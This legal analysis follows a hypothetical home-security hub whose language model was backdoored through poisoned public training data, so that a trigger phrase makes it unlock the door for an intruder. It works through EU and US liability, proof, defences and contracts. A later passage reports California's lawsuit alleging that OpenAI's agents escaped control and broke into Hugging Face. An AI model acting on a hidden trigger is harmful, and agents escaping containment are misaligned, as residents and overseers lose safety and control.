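Whether the integrator must pay for the lost income of the resident's home business depends on why the business closed. If it closed because the resident was in hospital, the loss results from a personal injury and the integrator must pay. If it closed because the hub had erased its customer records, the loss results from damage to professional data, which the Directive excludes. The Directive also does not cover financial loss without injury or damage to property or private data. The resident should therefore keep evidence of why the business closed.

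The resident can claim for an object used for both work and private life, such as a laptop, but not for data used for both, such as a folder of files. The legislators made this distinction to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

Compensation for the lost photographs may also be limited. A family that can restore them from a backup for free has lost nothing. Without a backup, the family can claim the cost of trying to recover them, but if they can't be recovered, their financial value may be small. Michot and Kristensen note that each country can decide whether to compensate people for the distress of losing irreplaceable photographs. In the country with the least generous rule, the resident might receive almost nothing for them.

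The new rules set no minimum for property damage claims, whereas under the old rules victims had to bear the first €500 themselves. Countries also cannot cap a company's total liability. Germany had a cap of €85 million, which claims could have exceeded if burglars had used one backdoor in thousands of homes.

Other laws can fill some of the gaps. The German government's bill preserves claims under the country's general negligence law, which can cover damage to professional property. But these claims depend on fault, and the EU has withdrawn a proposal that would have made such claims over AI easier to prove.

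### What makes the hub defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Among other things, courts must consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and, for a product meant to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so.

The hub would probably fail this test. People buy a security system to keep strangers out, and this one let a stranger in because he knew an odd phrase. A warning in the manual that "AI can make mistakes" would not change that, because listing an unsafe product's dangers does not make it safe.

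The integrator could argue that no lock is perfectly secure and that a product is not defective merely because a criminal defeats it. That is true of a good lock that a burglar spends an hour drilling through, and the recitals refer only to vulnerabilities that make a product less safe than the public may expect. But here the intruder gave the hub a command and it carried out the command, so he did not overcome its protection.

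Once experts have shown that one hub has the backdoor, other owners may not have to examine theirs. The Directive's recitals allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in a 2015 case about pacemakers, and also allowed compensation for the surgery needed to replace them. Owners of hubs with a dormant backdoor are in a weaker position than the pacemaker patients, because disconnecting a hub does not require surgery. Without an injury, damaged property or lost private data, they have no claim under the Directive, although sales law may entitle them to a repair or a refund.

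### How the resident can prove the case

The resident must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be difficult without inside information, especially if the hub erased its own records along with the photographs.

Article 9 addresses this problem. If the resident presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The resident could ask the integrator for:

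- the weights in the hub and their hashes
- the bill of materials
- the results of any backdoor scans
- complaints from other customers
- records of updates

The judge can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may see a document, so secrecy alone is not enough reason to refuse disclosure. The Directive covers disclosure by the defendant but leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. This gives the resident a reason to sue the developer as well as the integrator, since the developer has the training records.

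National differences may affect how much evidence the resident gets. Inside Privacy reports that Denmark's bill lets courts order a company to create new documents by compiling existing information. Finland's bill lets courts decide only how a company presents evidence that already exists, and does not allow fines to enforce such orders.

Article 10 then lets courts presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them. Each presumption works differently in a case about a backdoor.

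| What the resident shows | What the court presumes | Use in the home-security case |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The hub was defective | Strong, if the integrator withholds the weights or scan results |
| The hub broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The hub was defective | Strong, if the resident can identify the breach |
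| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances | The hub was defective | Good, if a witness or recording shows that the lock opened for a stranger |
| The hub was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage | Good for the injury: intruders get in when locks fail |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Useful if nobody knows the trigger phrase |

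Michot and Kristensen point out that breaches of the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act can lead to the presumption about safety rules. The presumption applies only if the product itself breaks a safety rule and that rule protects against the kind of damage the resident suffered. A late incident report would not qualify, because it does not make the hub itself less safe. A failure to scan the model is a borderline case, since it breaches a duty about how the manufacturer works rather than a requirement for the finished hub. The resident would do better to show that the hub lacked adequate protection against unauthorised access.

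Timing also limits this presumption. The Cyber Resilience Act's design rules do not apply to a hub placed on the market in January 2027, so the resident would have to rely on older rules, such as those for radio equipment. The presumption will be much more useful for hubs placed on the market from 11 December 2027, when the Act's design rules start to apply.

The last presumption in the table matters most if the phrase is lost. The recitals give AI as an example of technology that can make proof excessively difficult, and a claimant does not have to explain how the system works. The resident still has to show that a defect was likely, for instance with evidence that the door had no signs of forced entry and that the same model had opened other doors. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although it is unclear whether the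 Directive allows that.

If an engineer can play the phrase to another hub and watch its lock open, the resident will hardly need the presumptions at all.

### Defences that will probably fail

Under Article 13, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the maker still owes the victim full compensation. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The article therefore rules out the integrator's most natural defence, that one criminal poisoned the data and another used the backdoor. The integrator can sue the criminals, but the resident can claim compensation from the integrator before the police find them.

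The resident's own carelessness can reduce the compensation, for example if the resident ignored repeated requests to install an update from the integrator that would have disconnected the model from the lock. The integrator can rarely argue this if the hub installs updates automatically.

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. The integrator cannot use this defence, because the backdoor was already in the hub then. Even if the backdoor had arrived later in an update, Article 11(2) would rule the defence out. The defence does not apply to defects in software under the manufacturer's control, or to a lack of updates needed for safety. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates.

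This rule makes it risky to ignore new discoveries, although the Directive does not require anyone to issue updates. If the integrator learned in 2028 that the model was poisoned and did nothing, it would be liable for a burglary in 2029 and could not argue that the hub had met the standards of 2027.

The same defence could work for the developer if someone had replaced its weights on the hosting platform after publication, and the developer's signature on the original file could help prove this. The defence does not work in the invented case because the backdoor was there from the start.

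The developer has one more defence, which applies if the hub's defect is due to the hub's design or to the integrator's instructions. It could argue that the integrator should never have let a general language model open a door without a PIN. This criticism is fair, but it probably does not excuse the developer, because the phrase would have done nothing with a clean model. A court could well find that the hub had two defects, one from each company.

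Complying with the law is not a defence unless the law itself required the defect. No law requires a backdoor, so the integrator cannot avoid liability by showing a CE marking or a passed inspection.

### A backdoor nobody could have found

Under the development-risk defence, a maker is not liable if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. Three features of the rule make this harder to prove than it sounds.

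Whether a defect was discoverable depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the integrator knew. Microsoft published its scanner for backdoored models in February 2026, so an integrator would not be helped by never having heard of it in January 2027. Having access to the model only over the internet would not help the integrator either, because the defect was discoverable if the developer could have scanned the weights.

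The date for assessing knowledge can also move. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the manufacturer placed the product on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer might argue that "or" lets it choose the earlier date. However, the recital on this defence mentions only the period of control, and the German government's bill uses the date on which the product left the manufacturer's control. If the later date applies, an integrator loses the defence for a backdoor that no method could find in 2027 if researchers publish a suitable method in 2028 and the integrator can still update the hub.

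The third difficulty is determining what must be undiscoverable for the defence to apply. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. The manufacturer argued that no available test could have found the crack. The court held that the defence covers dangers that nobody could have known about, not a known danger that tests fail to find in a particular item. By 2027, the industry knew that attackers could put backdoors in models. If courts apply this reasoning to AI, the defence will fail for practically every backdoor, however well hidden.

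The German approach fits strict liability better than a test of whether the defect in the particular product could be discovered, because that test would reward companies for selling products that they know nobody can check. The integrator could reply that the Directive's wording, whether "the defectiveness could be discovered", suggests the defect in the particular product. It could add that every copy of a poisoned model has the same flaw, unlike one bad bottle in a batch. These arguments have some force, and the German judgment concerned the old rules and does not bind courts elsewhere.

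The resident can also avoid the dispute by arguing that the hub is defective because it opens the front door on a voice command alone, without checking who is speaking. Anyone could have noticed that design flaw in 2027, so the state of research on backdoors is irrelevant to this claim.

The defence remains most plausible for a backdoor built to evade every published scanner, in a product whose other safeguards were good. The outcome would then depend on where the injured person lives, because EU rules generally apply that country's law if the product was on sale there. For example, a resident of Helsinki could win a case that a resident of Prague would lose over the same model of hub.

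| Country | Development-risk defence | Latest known stage of the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | No | Draft, August 2026 |
| Germany | Yes, except for some genetically engineered products | Act published, October 2026 |
| Hungary | Yes, with limits for medicines | Adopted, December 2025 |
| Croatia | Yes | Adopted, July 2026 |
| Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Netherlands, Slovakia, Sweden | Yes, sometimes with exceptions for particular sectors | Drafts, August 2026 |

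The positions on the defence come from Inside Privacy and Reed Smith, and the drafts may have changed since August. Luxembourg also excluded the defence under the old rules, but by August it had made no known public progress on its new law.

Countries that want to keep an existing exclusion of the defence must notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. After that, a country can still remove the defence for specific categories of products if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. It must send the Commission its proposal and wait up to six months for an opinion. A government could therefore remove the defence for AI systems that control locks, for example, but probably not for all products at once.

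### Time limits for a dormant backdoor

The resident has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If the police blamed a faulty motor and experts discovered the backdoor two years later, the three years would normally start with the discovery.

Claims also have an absolute limit of ten years from the date the product was placed on the market. For the hub from January 2027, the limit expires in January 2037. If an intruder first uses the phrase in 2038, the resident's claim will have expired before the injury happens.

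The Directive extends the limit to 25 years for personal injuries whose symptoms appear slowly, such as diseases from harmful substances. The extension will not help in the home-security case, because the injury is obvious at once, even though the defect stays hidden for years.

A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, but a routine update does not. Under the recitals, a software update or a system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification. If the integrator replaced the hub's model in 2032 with one that could also control the gas heating, the modified hub would probably get a new ten-year period. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid major upgrades, since they prolong liability. Ten years is usually enough for cheap gadgets, but door locks and heating systems can stay in a house for much longer.

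### Who pays first, and who can get the money back

The integrator and a commercial developer are jointly and severally liable, so the resident can demand the full amount from either. The resident will usually choose the integrator, whose name is on the hub. Terms of service that exclude liability for the AI do not affect this claim, because Article 15 bans contractual limits on what a company owes the injured person. If the resident's insurer has already paid, it can take over the claim.

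The companies then divide the cost among themselves under national law. The Bundesregierung's bill bases each company's share on the circumstances, particularly on which of them mainly caused the damage. Suppose the integrator pays the resident €50,000 and a German court attributes 60% of the damage to the developer. The integrator can recover

0.6 × €50,000 = €30,000.

The integrator would stress that the developer trained its model on anonymous public contributions. The developer would answer that the integrator gave the model control of a lock without a second check. Both arguments are good, so each party's share of the loss is hard to predict. If the developer is insolvent, the integrator bears the whole loss.

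Contracts can change this result, since the ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person. The Directive expressly allows an integrator to give up its claim against a software supplier that was a micro or small enterprise, roughly one with fewer than 50 employees, when it placed the component on the market. It does not state whether an integrator can do the same for a large developer. According to Inside Privacy, the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, and the German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements. On that view, large developers can also use these agreements, subject to national rules on unfair terms. An integrator should therefore check a model's licence before building on the model, because a standard disclaimer could cost the integrator the €30,000.

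| Who has paid | Whom it can pursue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's insurer | Integrator or commercial developer | It must prove the same case as the resident |
| Integrator | Commercial developer | Uncertain shares; waivers and disclaimers in the contract |
| Integrator | Developer of a non-commercial open-source model | No claim under the Directive, and usually no warranty |
| Integrator or developer | Publisher of HouseCommands | Probably not liable under the Directive; a claim would need a contract or proof of negligence |
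| Any of them | The attacker and the intruder | The police have not found them |

If the integrator has gone bankrupt and the developer is exempt, the resident may receive nothing. The Directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for such victims, but does not require them to.

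## Who can be sued under United States law?

If the burglary happened in California, the injured resident could sue the integrator that made the hub and would have a good chance of winning, even if the police never found the criminals. A business that only loses money because of a poisoned model is usually in a weaker position, because its contract with the supplier largely determines what it can recover.

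The United States has no equivalent of the EU's Product Liability Directive. Most of these claims arise under state law, which judges have developed case by case. Eastland reports that few precedents settle who pays for harm caused by AI agents or how careful developers must be. The closest rulings concern cars, medicines, chatbots and ordinary software, so applying them to a poisoned model requires inference.

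| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Best target after the burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A company took too little care and so caused the injury | Integrator |
| Strict product liability | A defect in the product caused the injury | Integrator, possibly also the developer and the shop |
| Breach of warranty | The product fell short of a promise, including promises implied by law | Shop or integrator, whichever sold the hub |
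| Consumer protection | A company misled customers or treated them unfairly | Any company that made a false security claim |

### Negligence and the criminals' part in the harm

The integrator clearly owes the resident a duty of care. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held a carmaker liable to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer and was hurt when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer but could have found the defect by inspecting it. The integrator is in a similar position with its downloaded model, although a backdoor is much harder to find than a defect in a wooden wheel.

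Whether the integrator took reasonable care is a harder question. Judge Learned Hand proposed a test in 1947 that American courts still use as a guide. A company is careless if it omits a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost the integrator $60,000 to make the hub ask for a PIN before it opens a door. Without the PIN, there is a 10% chance that a flaw in the assistant will lead to a $1 million injury in one of its customers' homes. The expected loss is $100,000, so the integrator should have added the PIN. In practice nobody knows *P* for a backdoor, and each side's expert will offer a different figure.

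The integrator would not be excused just because its competitors don't scan their models either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most of the industry did not supply them. Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can find that a whole industry has been careless.

The resident must also prove a likelihood above 50% that the precaution would have prevented the injury. This is easy to prove for the PIN, because the intruder did not know one. For a backdoor scan, the 88% detection rate of Microsoft's scanner would be enough if experts agreed that the hub's model resembled the ones Microsoft tested. That resemblance would be hard to show if the hub's model processed sound directly.

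The integrator will argue that two criminals caused the injury. American courts sometimes hold that a later crime relieves a careless company of liability for the harm, and they call such a crime a *superseding cause*. But a crime generally does not have this effect if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. A home-security hub is meant to keep intruders out, so a court is unlikely to treat an intruder's crime as an unforeseeable, superseding cause.

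The integrator has a slightly better argument that it could not foresee the attacker who poisoned the dataset, because companies have far less experience with poisoned models than with burglars. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) answers a similar argument about autonomous agents by saying that a company has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens, and that published incidents put companies on notice. The paper relies mostly on cases from Commonwealth countries, but American law has a similar principle. The integrator could foresee that a tampered assistant might let in a burglar, even if not through this phrase or this dataset.

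A claim against the developer of Household-4B depends more on what the developer knew about the model's use. The developer of a general language model can plausibly deny that it foresaw a burglary, but that denial is less plausible from a company that trained its model on voice commands for controlling household devices.

The hosting platform has a stronger defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts would have to decide whether a file of weights is "information", but the platform would have a good argument that it only published another company's file. Section 230 would not protect the platform's own statements, such as a badge marking the model as safe.

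### A manufacturing defect or a design defect

In a strict liability claim, the kind of defect matters. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of state law many courts follow, distinguishes three kinds:

- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.
- A *design defect* is a danger in the intended design itself. In many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.
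- A *warning defect* is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger.

The second and third kinds bring back many of the arguments about reasonable care, so the resident would prefer to prove a manufacturing defect.

Poisoned data looks like a manufacturing defect if the developer intended to build a model that behaved normally. Nobody at the company wanted the backdoor, just as a food company does not want glass in its jars. The integrator can reply that every copy of the model is identical and that the training program ran as the developer instructed. On that view, the developer chose a bad dataset as part of the model's design.

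California's definition of a manufacturing defect favours the resident. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court said a product has such a defect if it differs from the maker's intended result *or* from other supposedly identical units. A flaw in every copy can therefore qualify if it differs from the intended result. But courts have often treated flaws shared by a whole product line as design defects, and a judge could do the same with a model. The classification may also depend on how the backdoor got into the model.

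| How the backdoor got into the hub | Is it a manufacturing defect in the hub? |
|---|---|
| An intruder replaced the weights on the integrator's server | Almost certainly: the hub contains a model the integrator never approved |
| An employee poisoned the integrator's fine-tuning data | Probably: the training departed from the integrator's plan |
| An attacker replaced the file on the hosting platform | Probably: the integrator meant to install the developer's real model |
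| An attacker added examples to a public dataset | Arguable: the developer followed its plan, but the result was not what it intended |

In the third row, the developer would have a good defence, because its own model was sound when published. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal court in New York rejected claims over the death of a woman who had taken a Tylenol capsule laced with cyanide. Someone had tampered with the medicine after it left the manufacturer's control, and the packaging was reasonably tamper-resistant. The decision would not help the developer in the invented case, because the attacker acted before the developer trained the model.

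The resident can claim both kinds of defect. If the court treats the poisoning as a design problem, the resident can point to a PIN requirement as a simple alternative design. California also lets claimants prove a design defect by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, and few users expect a security system to accept commands from a stranger.

California courts hold shops and distributors strictly liable too, but many states protect sellers that only passed a product on. Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia do not recognise strict product liability in tort, so a resident there would have to sue for negligence or breach of warranty.

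### Whether a model is a product

The hub is a physical product, so the integrator cannot escape strict liability by arguing that software is not a product, but the developer can make that argument. The most discussed ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot app. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with the app's characters. She blamed the app's design, including the way its characters imitated people.

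According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict liability did not apply because the app was software, not a tangible good. In May 2025 the judge let the claim proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that she treated the app as a product where the alleged defect was in its design, but not where the complaint was about ideas or expressions within it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) traces this reasoning to earlier cases about addictive social media platforms.

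The distinction works well for the home-security case, because unlocking a door is not an idea. It would work less well for a poisoned model that gave false medical advice when its input contained a trigger. The model's developer could argue that the harm came from the content of the answer, which the US Constitution protects as speech. But the judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a language model's output is speech.

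The ruling also addresses component suppliers. Garcia sued Google as well, alleging that the app's underlying model originated there. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida stated in its *Order* (2025) that a component maker can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into a product that became defective as a result.

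She added that Google would not be a component supplier if the app's makers had only used technology similar to something Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property, AI technology and customised computing services, which was enough for the claim to continue. The developer of Household-4B supplied the actual weights in the hub. If the backdoor makes those weights defective, it does not matter that the developer had no part in designing the hub.

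A developer that gave away the weights might avoid strict liability, which applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing such products. A company that releases free models to attract paying customers is at greater risk than a university, as in the EU. Neither would be liable for aiding and abetting if it did not know about the backdoor, because the judge in *Garcia* required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and overlooking warning signs is not enough.

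*Garcia* has limited authority. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and one trial court does not bind another. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the decision. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that early victories like this may give claimants false hope.

The publisher of the poisoned dataset is better protected. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents, distinguishing it from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because they are technical tools. The resident could argue that HouseCommands is more like a chart, since developers feed it to a machine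 and nobody reads it for its ideas. But a dataset is less directly connected to the injury than a chart that a pilot follows, and a publisher that gives it away is probably not in the business of selling it.

### AB 316 and shared blame

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried a version of that defence in a Canadian tribunal after its chatbot promised a customer a discount. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

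AB 316 will make little difference in the home-security case, because the integrator would blame the attacker, the intruder and the developer, and the law expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company could also still argue that nobody could have foreseen a model's behaviour, which may in practice closely resemble the defence the law forbids. That argument may not persuade a jury, though. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

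Blaming the criminals can reduce what the integrator pays, even if their crimes do not break the chain of causation. In a California negligence case, each defendant can be made to pay all of the economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Suppose the resident has $100,000 of economic losses and $200,000 of pain and suffering. The jury assigns 30% of the fault to the integrator, 10% to the developer and 60% to the two criminals. The integrator then owes

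$100,000 + 0.3 × $200,000 = $160,000.

The resident could collect another $20,000 from the developer for pain and suffering, but could not collect the criminals' $120,000 share unless the police find them. In a state that limits each defendant to its own share of every loss, the integrator would owe only $90,000. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the criminals' involvement would not reduce the integrator's liability to the resident.

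Strict liability can again help the resident. In strict liability cases, California courts generally do not let companies in the same supply chain use this rule to divide the victim's compensation among themselves. If the developer were bankrupt, the integrator would also have to pay the developer's share of the damages for pain and suffering.

### Why businesses usually depend on their contracts

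Suppose a wholesaler installs the same assistant in its warehouse. Someone says the trigger phrase, the assistant erases the stock records, and the wholesaler loses $2 million in orders, but nobody is hurt. In most states, the *economic-loss rule* prevents a buyer from suing in negligence or strict liability if a product has caused only financial loss. The rule is meant to stop companies from using tort law to escape a bargain they made. If the product damages *other* property, the buyer can usually sue in tort, but courts may disagree about whether computer files count as other property. The resident's family would face the same dispute over its lost photographs.

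The wholesaler must therefore rely on its contract. For sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every state has adopted, implies a warranty of merchantability, a merchant's promise that its goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A merchant breaches this warranty by selling a hub that erases its files on a stranger's command. The Code clearly covers a physical hub and often covers software sold with one, but it probably does not cover a model that customers use only over the internet.

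Sellers can disclaim the warranty in clear language, for instance by selling the product "as is". They can also exclude compensation for indirect losses, such as the wholesaler's lost orders. Courts generally enforce such terms between businesses but presume it unfair to exclude compensation for an injury caused by consumer goods. So the integrator can limit the wholesaler's claim much more easily than the resident's.

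The table shows how little a business may get under model suppliers' standard terms. It uses terms published in 2024 and 2025, but suppliers revise these often, and large customers can negotiate their own.

| Supplier | Promise about the model or service | Indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's legal costs) | Limit on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business terms | It will materially match its documentation | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims against the customer | Generally the fees paid over 12 months |
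| Anthropic, commercial terms | Mostly "as is" | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims, including over training data | Generally the fees paid over 12 months |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 licence | "As is" | The user covers third-party claims against Meta that arise from its use of the model | No lost profits or indirect losses |

None of these indemnities covers harm from a backdoor. OpenAI and Anthropic also promise to protect customers' data, but that promise covers the security of their systems, not whether someone has poisoned the model. A customer could argue that a backdoored model does not match its documentation, though documentation rarely states that a model has no hidden behaviour.

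If a contract capped the supplier's liability at the previous 12 months' fees, and the wholesaler had paid $50,000 in that time, it would recover at most 2.5% of its $2 million loss. The Llama licence is even harsher for an integrator, which might have to pay Meta's costs as well as its own if an injured customer sued Meta over a product built on the model.

Conventional security suppliers offer similar terms. CrowdStrike, whose software protects companies' computers, typically warrants that its services meet general industry standards and materially match their documentation. Its customer agreements generally include indemnities for intellectual property claims. For one premium service, it also offers a limited warranty that covers some of the costs of a security breach, and it has bought insurance for that risk. A model supplier could offer a similar warranty for backdoors, although insurers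 have little experience of how often backdoors occur.

A specific promise about security can help support a lawsuit. Gross (2026), in *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*, reports on a February 2026 ruling about a ransomware attack on the software company Blackbaud. Insurers had paid for their customers' losses and sued Blackbaud for breach of contract. A lower court dismissed the cases, but Delaware's Supreme Court revived them because the insurers had adequately described a breach, which they must still prove.

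### What Delta v. CrowdStrike can and cannot tell a business

Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike is the closest test of what a software supplier owes a business customer. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and claims to have lost more than $500 million. The case raises the question of whether a customer can recover more than its contract allows, which would also arise with a compromised AI model, although the CrowdStrike failure was an accident and involved no AI model.

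Delta's contract limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any remaining claims to be worth no more than "single-digit-millions". Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse *gross* negligence, so Delta has a strong reason to prove it. Georgia law defines gross negligence as a failure to take even slight care.

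On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed three important claims to continue:

- **Gross negligence.** Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer.
- **Computer trespass.** Delta alleged that CrowdStrike installed the update although Delta had opted out of automatic updates.
- **Part of the fraud claim.** Stempel, reporting for Reuters, describes a narrowed claim that CrowdStrike falsely promised not to introduce an unauthorised "back door".

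Transportation Today reports instead that the judge threw out the fraud claims. The accounts are probably compatible, because in the passage it quotes, the judge rejects only claims about statements made before the parties signed their contract in June 2022. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, so the court will not decide in this case whether software is a product.

The judge rejected Delta's general arguments against the economic-loss rule, noting that both companies were sophisticated and could have agreed to avoid the rule. Georgia judges can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail, so the claims that survived are not necessarily strong. The parties are still exchanging evidence, according to the latest known update, CrowdStrike's report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026.

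Each surviving claim would be harder to make about a poisoned model. One ordinary test might have revealed CrowdStrike's error, but the backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues built passed ordinary tests. A supplier that tested its model and missed a backdoor has taken at least slight care. Gross negligence is more plausible if the supplier ran no tests or ignored a warning about its dataset. A trespass claim would need an unauthorised installation, such as a poisoned update forced on a customer that had refused updates. A fraud claim would need proof that the supplier knew its promise was false or did not care whether it was true, so an honest supplier that did not know about the backdoor should win.

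Airline passengers also sued CrowdStrike directly. CrowdStrike (2025) reported that a federal court in Texas dismissed their case because a federal law on airline deregulation overrides state claims about airline services. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld that decision in May without giving reasons of its own. The passengers' defeat is therefore weak evidence about the liability of software suppliers outside the airline industry.

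*Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a federal judge in January allowed Delta's customers to pursue some previously dismissed claims against the airline over its IT outage. A company that deploys a poisoned model could likewise face claims from its customers while its contract limits what it can recover from the supplier.

### Promises of security a company did not have

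The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, can act against a company for misleading customers even if nobody has been hurt. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them.

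In 2020 the FTC settled a case against Tapplock, which sold internet-connected padlocks and advertised them as "unbreakable". Security researchers had found ways to open the locks and get at users' data. The settlement required Tapplock to set up a security programme and undergo independent assessments, but did not impose a fine.

The integrator would risk similar action if it advertised, without ever checking, that strangers could not open its hub by voice. This standard is stricter for companies than the False Claims Act, which requires knowledge or recklessness. The FTC can also treat poor security as an unfair practice even if the company made no false statement. It must then show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial harm, that customers could not reasonably avoid the harm, and that other benefits did not outweigh it.

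State attorneys general enforce similar laws and can often obtain penalties for a first offence, which the FTC usually cannot. The most prominent current example is the lawsuit California's Attorney General filed against OpenAI on 16 November, following investigations into the company's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI has said it is strengthening its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

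California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns how the company developed and tested its models. It does not involve poisoned training data, but the same theory could make a developer liable for statements about its training process, such as a false claim that it screens every dataset. California also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights shared by a community. That claim would be harder to bring over a small number of vulnerable hubs.

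California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If the integrator had sold 10,000 hubs with the same false security claim and the court counted each sale, the maximum penalty would be

10,000 × $2,500 = $25 million.

The state would receive that money, not the injured resident. But consumer protection law can help owners of hubs in which the backdoor is still dormant. These owners generally cannot sue in negligence or strict liability because they have suffered no injury. If they bought the hub because of a false security claim, they can argue that they overpaid and seek a full or partial refund.

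## Who should bear the loss?

European law makes the integrator compensate the injured resident no matter how careful it was, and American law will often lead to the same result. Lawyers, economists and officials disagree about whether that is right. They argue about prevention as well as fairness, because a company that expects to pay for the harm a backdoor causes has a reason to keep backdoors out of its products.

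In the best-known economic answer, Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, proposed that the law place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that he wanted to minimise the combined cost of injuries and the precautions against them, the hardship of losses that fall on a few people, and the expense of running the legal system. He thought simple strict liability rules would do this better than inquiries into fault.

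### The candidates

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The law professor Gabriel Weil favours strict liability for developers of the most advanced models, and his *Your AI Breaks It?* compares their work to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In a poisoning case, the developer is a strong candidate to bear the loss because one successful check by the developer protects every company that uses the model.

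Schneier argues that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, so the deployer should be responsible for its actions as it would be for an employee's. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility for mistakes by replacing its staff with AI. This is a good reason to let a victim claim against the deployer, but a deployer can rarely find a backdoor. The deployer may therefore be the right company to pay the victim first, but not the right one to bear the final loss.

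EU legislators made the integrator mainly responsible to the victim. In the home-security case, the integrator could have required a PIN. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would similarly reduce a developer's liability if a company further down the supply chain had removed the model's safeguards.

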